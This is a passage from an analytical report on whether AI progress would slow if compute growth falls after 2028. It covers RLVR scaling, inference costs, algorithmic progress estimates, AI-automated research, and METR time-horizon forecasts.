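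To include pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about 100 times as much training compute. In these terms, equal gains require

inference increase = (pretraining increase)^1.5 = (RLVR increase)^0.5

which gives the following exchange rates:

| Pretraining | Inference | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6x | 10x | 100x |
| 10x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 100x (one early GPT generation) | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

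By this calculation, the hundredfold increase in RLVR that Ord still thought possible is equivalent to a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining, or a little over a year of growth on Nesov's trend. A millionfold increase would take 11 years if training compute grew 3.55-fold a year, and 41 years if it grew 1.4-fold.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, though their experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3.

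The result is very sensitive to this slope. If the slope doubled, RLVR would be as effective as inference, and one GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much RLVR compute rather than a million times as much. A 1,000-fold increase would take 5.5 years at 3.55-fold annual growth. However, OpenAI may already have had a better method than GRPO, in which case less of this improvement is still to come. The evidence supports Ord's view that RLVR scales worse than pretraining, but doesn't show how much worse.

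### What longer reasoning costs

RLVR also teaches a model to use much longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated this effect from the improvement at a fixed number of tokens. On three tests, most of an early reasoning model's gain came from using more tokens, up to 30 times as many.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
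|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This division understates RLVR's contribution, since the base model could not have used the additional tokens well without RLVR. But the costs do differ, because a developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Each additional user adds to the cost of inference, so a larger user base does not spread it out.

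Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, a rate of about 5-fold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI acknowledged that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than in other work.

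Ord is concerned about the cost of the newest abilities, while Epoch AI's figures show how quickly that cost falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both effects in price data. The price of a given benchmark score had fallen fast, but much of the progress on hard benchmarks had come from more expensive models.

Part of the rise in cost also comes from models taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model should use more compute for a week's work than for an hour's, and that its cost should be compared with what a person would charge. On METR's tasks, at the length leading models complete half the time, the models cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share has not risen as they improved. If half of the attempts fail, each success costs about 6% as much as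 a human, plus the cost of identifying the failures. Models could therefore reason for considerably longer before people became cheaper.

### Inference when chips are scarce

The supply of chips limits how much AI can be used, even where it is cheaper than human labour. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can serve only a tenth as many requests if every answer takes ten times as many tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents based on leading models. If each task took ten times as many tokens, those agents would complete only as many tasks as 3 to 17 million agents would at today's token use per task. Adding enough hardware to make up the difference would take 2.5 years if computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and far longer if growth slowed.

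A shortage of compute would therefore raise the price of the best models. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents and histories. It expects those willing to pay to bid up the price of the newest abilities, while ordinary users move to smaller models. These users might still see steady improvement, because smaller models are quickly catching up with today's best.

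RLVR would compete for the same chips, since most of its work is generating attempts at problems. This work is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, some chips generate attempts while others update the model and send out new parameters. A developer could probably use smaller sites for generation, or chips that are idle when few users are online. RLVR could therefore keep growing for a while even if no single site gets much larger.

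Developers can also concentrate inference compute where it is most valuable. A company can't give every user a thousand times as much, but it can use that much on a few problems in its own research. Test results obtained with that much compute could keep rising while the models most people can afford improve more slowly, so Ord expects benchmarks that don't account for cost to obscure some of the slowdown. If a developer can tell which of the expensive answers are right, it can train its next model on them, which turns a recurring cost into a one-time cost.

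## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth

Developers also improve models by finding methods that get more out of each FLOP. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less training compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a developer that keeps its old budget gets a model that would otherwise have cost three times as much to train. Researchers express this as effective compute:

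effective compute = A × C

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If that gain triples every year, a common estimate, and training compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's series, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. If growth in training compute fell to 1.4-fold a year and the gain from algorithms kept tripling, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, which is about 40% slower in logarithmic terms. To prevent any slowdown, algorithms would have to improve 3 × 3.55 / 1.4 = 7.6-fold a year.

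### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used 230 language models to fit a formula that relates loss to model size, data and time. Its first author, Anson Ho, reviewed the later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One of them, from a December 2025 study he co-wrote, is sixfold a year, based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

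In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how much the time horizon rises with compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly differ between sizes. They used this to estimate how much of the historical rise came from compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and measured how quickly that compute fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

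| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 2–37x |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6x | 2–50x |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x |

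The ranges are 95% intervals in the first three rows and 80% intervals in the last two. Scher's range is for a forecast of 20-fold progress for the following year.

The figures differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Scher measured how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Those developers can use distillation, and DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it doesn't let the leading developer go further on the same compute. Rapid catch-up would help smaller developers stay close behind the leaders during a compute slowdown, but the leaders would have to rely on frontier progress, which is estimated at roughly 3- to 10-fold.

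Estimates of algorithmic progress are unreliable. Few models have known training compute, so a single pair can distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and probably used a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting this error, the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

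*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. One is the 2024 estimate, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is based on falling prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can change at different rates. Comparisons of individual models also point to rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

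### Gains that appear only at larger scale

If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are transformers, the design behind almost all language models since 2017, and Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain such a gain. He considers two other explanations: developers have spent billions of dollars on better training data, including synthetic data, and some methods become more valuable as training compute increases.

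Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the second effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, compared with the 21.7-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

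They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, they attributed the gains since 2012 as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
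| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the decade's progress might amount to only about a 20-fold gain. The 2024 study credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total. It cautioned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to put more compute to use, which is what Gundlach and colleagues found.

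Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new invention, because an existing algorithm's advantage can grow with compute. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a transformer of fixed design appears to improve about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays constant at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how analysts could mistake a single improvement of this kind for a steady flow of new ones.

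If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. The apparent gain over an LSTM rises with roughly the 0.35 power of compute (ln 1.63 / ln 4.1), so it would grow only 12% a year if compute grew 1.4-fold a year. If 88% of the usual threefold annual progress depends on scale in this way, total algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow about 2.1-fold a year, half the multiple calculated on the assumption that algorithmic progress is unaffected.

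The 88% share is uncertain, however. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data and left out reinforcement learning. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

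Developers may also have found scale-dependent methods because they were looking for them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a developer expecting ever larger runs has little reason to search for methods that suit a fixed compute budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for such methods, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. This could soften the slowdown, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

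### How experiments produce better algorithms

Slower compute growth would also reduce the number of experiments developers can run. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of innovation to describe this, and base their forecast of time horizons on it:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is compute for experiments. The constant λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

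growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster too. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate settles when the two grow equally fast:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of E

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Ho and Whitfill estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so algorithms (A) would improve almost as fast as experimental compute (E) grows, with both rates measured logarithmically. Halving the growth rate of E would eventually halve that of A. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

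This version leaves out researchers, on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

The calculation for OpenAI uses assumed values of 0.67 for α and 1.6-fold a year for staff growth. The table shows the steady-state result for several growth rates of experimental compute, with λ/β fixed at 0.95.

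| Growth in experimental compute | Algorithms, compute only | Algorithms, with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55x a year | 3.3x | 2.0x |
| 2.5x a year | 2.4x | 1.8x |
| 1.4x a year | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| None | no lasting growth | 1.35x |

Including labour in the equation makes the predicted slowdown considerably milder, provided that hiring continues. But the same investors pay for chips and staff, so growth in both would probably slow if they lost confidence. The version with labour also gives only twofold progress at the historical growth in compute, which is below most estimates. Its constants may be wrong, or part of the measured progress may come from larger training runs, which the equation leaves out.

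The effect on experiments also depends on what causes the slowdown. A shortage of power at single sites would hardly affect experiments, because developers can spread them over many smaller sites. A shortage of chips would affect experiments more, and a shortage of money would affect them most.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The equation with labour assumes that about 0.5% more labour can offset a 1% cut in E, however little compute each researcher already has. But a large team with very few chips might have many ideas and no way to test them.

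Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour increases while compute stays fixed, assuming the two initially matter equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 (as in the equation) | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x |

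If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 1 or above, a sufficiently large workforce could make up for almost any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the available compute limits research effort no matter how much labour is added.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that larger training runs may require larger experiments. If so, a fixed amount of experimental compute allows fewer useful tests each year, and compute is harder to replace than it appears from the raw totals. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could resolve the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is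 to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### AI systems as researchers

If the elasticity is 1, the equation with labour requires research labour to grow about 11-fold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold. No company can hire people that fast for long, but it might be able to increase its number of AI agents that fast. An 11-fold increase exceeds the 4.6-fold growth Epoch AI found in the world's capacity for running agents, but developers could give research a larger share of that capacity and use more capable agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could grow that fast only because it started very small. AI agents also need chips, so a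 chip shortage would limit them as well as their experiments.

Those who expect automated research to speed up progress point to a feedback loop, in which better models find better algorithms, which produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if

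return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that both triple each year, so the return is 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when effective compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

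The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would be 2–4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than productivity on human tasks, because research needs compute as well as labour.

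The 15% threshold is very uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 4% gain would not. However, if much of that progress came from larger training runs, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still help. In the same model, a gain of 9% per point multiplies the effect of growth in staff and experimental compute by 1 / (1 − 0.09 × 6.5) = 2.4, and a gain of 4% multiplies it by about 1.35. But if staff and compute grow more slowly, the loop has less growth to multiply, so it can offset a compute slowdown only if AI's contribution keeps getting stronger.

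There are signs that AI is contributing more to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller change at OpenAI, where contributors to the coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system would not by itself make progress accelerate, because each further improvement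 could still take more effort than the last.

The opposing argument is that experiments will remain the bottleneck however many researchers there are. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. Methods that look useless at small scale can also work at large scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. A developer limited to small experiments could therefore choose the wrong methods and overlook the best ones.

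Researchers at METR tested how far agents get when given more money. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 worth of labour on this task per 1% improvement. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as the agents finding the easy improvements first. The test covered only one narrow task, but it suggests that running more copies of an agent is a poor replacement for better agents or larger experiments.

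Better data may offer a way around the bottleneck. AI systems could write and check problems for RLVR, and Ho thinks better training environments alone might drive rapid progress. He still leans towards the view that compute bottlenecks are strong, and considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence. In the years just after 2028, automated research would most plausibly offset part of a compute slowdown. To offset all of it, AI would have to contribute far more to research than it did by mid-2026, and experiments would have to use much less compute than they do now.

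### How long the slowdown would take to show

Algorithmic progress would not slow as soon as compute did. The reader of *Slowdown After 2028* who expected visible effects in 2031 or 2032 guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, though he stressed that his confidence was low. One reason for the delay is that companies growing at full speed waste resources, and with a fixed stock of chips and a stable workforce they would learn to get more out of both.

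The ideas-production equation gives a way to check this guess. With E and L fixed, the growth rate g of algorithms falls as improvements get harder to find, and it halves after

1 / (β × g) years

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, its growth rate g is ln 3, or about 1.1 per year, and a delay of two to three years implies a β of about 0.3 to 0.45. Whitfill and colleagues instead expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months while compute is growing fast, which requires a β closer to 1. With β at 1, the rate of progress would halve in about 11 months.

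The delay is longer if experimental compute keeps growing at 1.4-fold a year. The rate of algorithmic progress, initially threefold, would halve after about 18 months if β is 1, and after three to five years if β is 0.3 to 0.45. If compute growth slowed sharply in 2029, the rate might therefore halve as early as 2030 or as late as 2034.

The direct effect of smaller increases in training compute would appear sooner, but it could also be delayed while developers learned to make full use of the systems they had just built. Rapid progress in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that better algorithms had made up for slower compute growth.

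## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If training and experimental compute grew more slowly, effective compute would too, after a delay. How much more slowly models would then improve depends on how closely their abilities follow effective compute. The most explicit attempt to answer that question measures ability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

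### A model of the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute. In growth rates, this means

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They take the growth rate of A from the ideas-production equation, in which algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow in step with total R&D compute, then

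growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its AI models both grew at roughly steady rates from 2018 to 2025. In this model, both rates can be steady only if γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. With λ/β at 0.95, the multiplier on compute growth is 0.89. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's series, the horizon grows 3.1-fold a year and doubles every 7.4 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

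The match doesn't prove that compute caused the growth, because OpenAI's staff also grew steadily over those years. By assumption, the model also excludes any self-sustaining acceleration by AI researchers. In the version of the model that includes labour, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model was also tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The test used 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope for all models and benchmarks explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups.

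The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models got larger. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the theory but not decisive, since they cover only two model families.

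### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from a spending projection OpenAI made in 2025, in which growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

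The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the growth happens at the slower rate. If growth becomes r times slower, a milestone that was due t years after the break arrives r × t years after it. On Nesov's figures r is 3.8, so a milestone due one year after the break comes nearly three years late, and one due three years after it comes more than eight years late.

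If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening curve suggests, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. But OpenAI has planned much more spending since 2025, which would make all these dates earlier even if growth still slowed in 2028.

### Faster progress since 2024

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the model implies. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

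With a multiplier of 0.89, horizons would grow tenfold a year only if compute grew about 13-fold a year. Developers' compute has grown far more slowly. Even in late 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because each dollar also bought more compute over time, their computing power was growing roughly sixfold and 4.5-fold. At those rates, the model would predict that horizons double every five to six months, and even this is too fast, because a growing share of the compute went to inference.

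One explanation for the faster growth in time horizons is a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. After two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months are about ten times as long as they would be if they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* counts this difference as about two extra years of progress, which developers got without raising compute costs any faster than before. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute.

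The benchmark data only partly fit this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. A rapid increase in RLVR could produce a steeper trend for a few years and then stop, so the steeper trend doesn't show whether faster progress will last.

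Some of the progress of 2026 may have come from larger training runs. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that Anthropic trained it with around 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the jump might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. If so, Mythos is evidence that training compute and ability are linked.

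### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence from inside a developer. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

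METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

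Outsiders can't check the main conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

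The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but R&D compute also includes experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

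software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the resulting gain and labour for 55%. Multiplying labour's 55% share by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour. The growth in compute is inferred partly from Anthropic's incentives, so this shows only that compute could explain much of the acceleration.

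Tadepalli's argument matters for the forecast because Whitfill and colleagues model R&D compute as a whole. The horizon has clearly not stayed proportional to training compute, but it may still depend heavily on experimental compute, which a shortage of chips or money would also restrict.

### Whether the acceleration is real

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from how progress is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024.

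This can't explain the growth since then. The best models already had time horizons of more than 30 minutes when METR published its original paper in March 2025. METR reported that horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

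### From 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold growth

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year lengthens the doubling time by a factor of 3.8:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln 3.55 / ln 1.4

A doubling time of 7 months would lengthen to about 26 months, and one of 4 months to about 15. If research staff still grew 1.6-fold a year, the version with labour gives doubling times of about 19 and 11 months instead.

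Applying the same factor to the 4-month trend assumes that whatever sped up progress after 2024 also depends on compute growth. The next table instead assumes that compute explains only the growth at the old 7-month rate, and that the rest comes from another source.

| Additional source of progress since 2024 | Doubling time after compute growth falls to 1.4-fold |
|---|---|
| One-time gain that has ended | about 26 months |
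| Depends on compute growth | about 15 months |
| Continues regardless of compute | about 7 months |

In the last case, horizons would keep doubling at their 2019–2025 pace even after a severe compute slowdown. The forecast therefore depends about as much on the cause of the recent acceleration as on the size of the slowdown.

### Milestones before and after 2028

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a convenient starting point because METR has closely analysed the errors in its result. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure.

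The interval is so wide because METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower it by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in task lengths might lower it by about 30%.

The table starts from 12 hours at 50% and 1.1 hours at 80%. It counts a week as 40 working hours, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000. In the slowdown columns, the doubling time rises to 15 or 26 months in mid-2028.

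| Milestone | 4-month doubling | With slowdown | 7-month doubling | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | late 2026 | late 2026 | early 2027 | early 2027 |
| One month, 50% | mid-2027 | mid-2027 | early 2028 | early 2028 |
| One month, 80% | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| One year, 50% | mid-2028 | late 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| One year, 80% | 2029 | 2033 | 2032 | 2043 |

On either trend, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues expected this milestone in 2033, which now looks too late given the progress since their forecast. On the 7-month trend, however, the margin is small. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, AI would not reach a one-month horizon until 2030, after the slowdown begins.

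Slower compute growth would mostly delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks and to do so more reliably. The delays could be shorter than those in the table, because AI progress would slow some time after compute growth does. If horizons began to grow more slowly only in mid-2030, two years after compute did, the one-year horizon at 80% reliability would be the only milestone in the table to arrive late, and only on the 7-month trend.

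An AI with a one-month horizon could not necessarily do every month-long job. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, while most work of that length involves other people. Horizons also differ between fields, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that gap persisted, horizons for visual computer use would be five to seven doublings behind and would reach one month after mid-2028, even on the 4-month doubling trend.

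Newer tests point to a similar gap in research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on abilities useful for AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that progress on some abilities remained exponential. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

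Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply and that the gap is widening. The argument relies heavily on data from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate changed as follows in 2026:

| Length of research task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
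| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough logistic curve through these figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. Both values are far below METR's, but the horizon still doubles about every five months. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The curve is unreliable that far from the measured tasks, but the slow growth agrees with Naam's finding at 80%. The OpenAI data therefore support Naam on the level of the horizon and on reliability, but not on the growth of the 50% horizon. They also mean that more of the practical-work milestones would fall after 2028 than the table suggests.

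### The threshold argument

Some forecasters care less about average progress than about whether AI reaches a decisive threshold, such as doing AI research without people. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that if models have not crossed such a threshold at roughly 2030 levels of compute, doing so could take decades. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* similarly predicts that either AI will be able to do most of what people can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) by around 2030, or progress will slow significantly because investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing exponentially.

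The argument works as follows. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute has a chance p of crossing the threshold. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(log₁₀ g)

The table assumes a p of 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Growth in compute | Tenfold increases per year | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55x | 0.55 | 11.6% |
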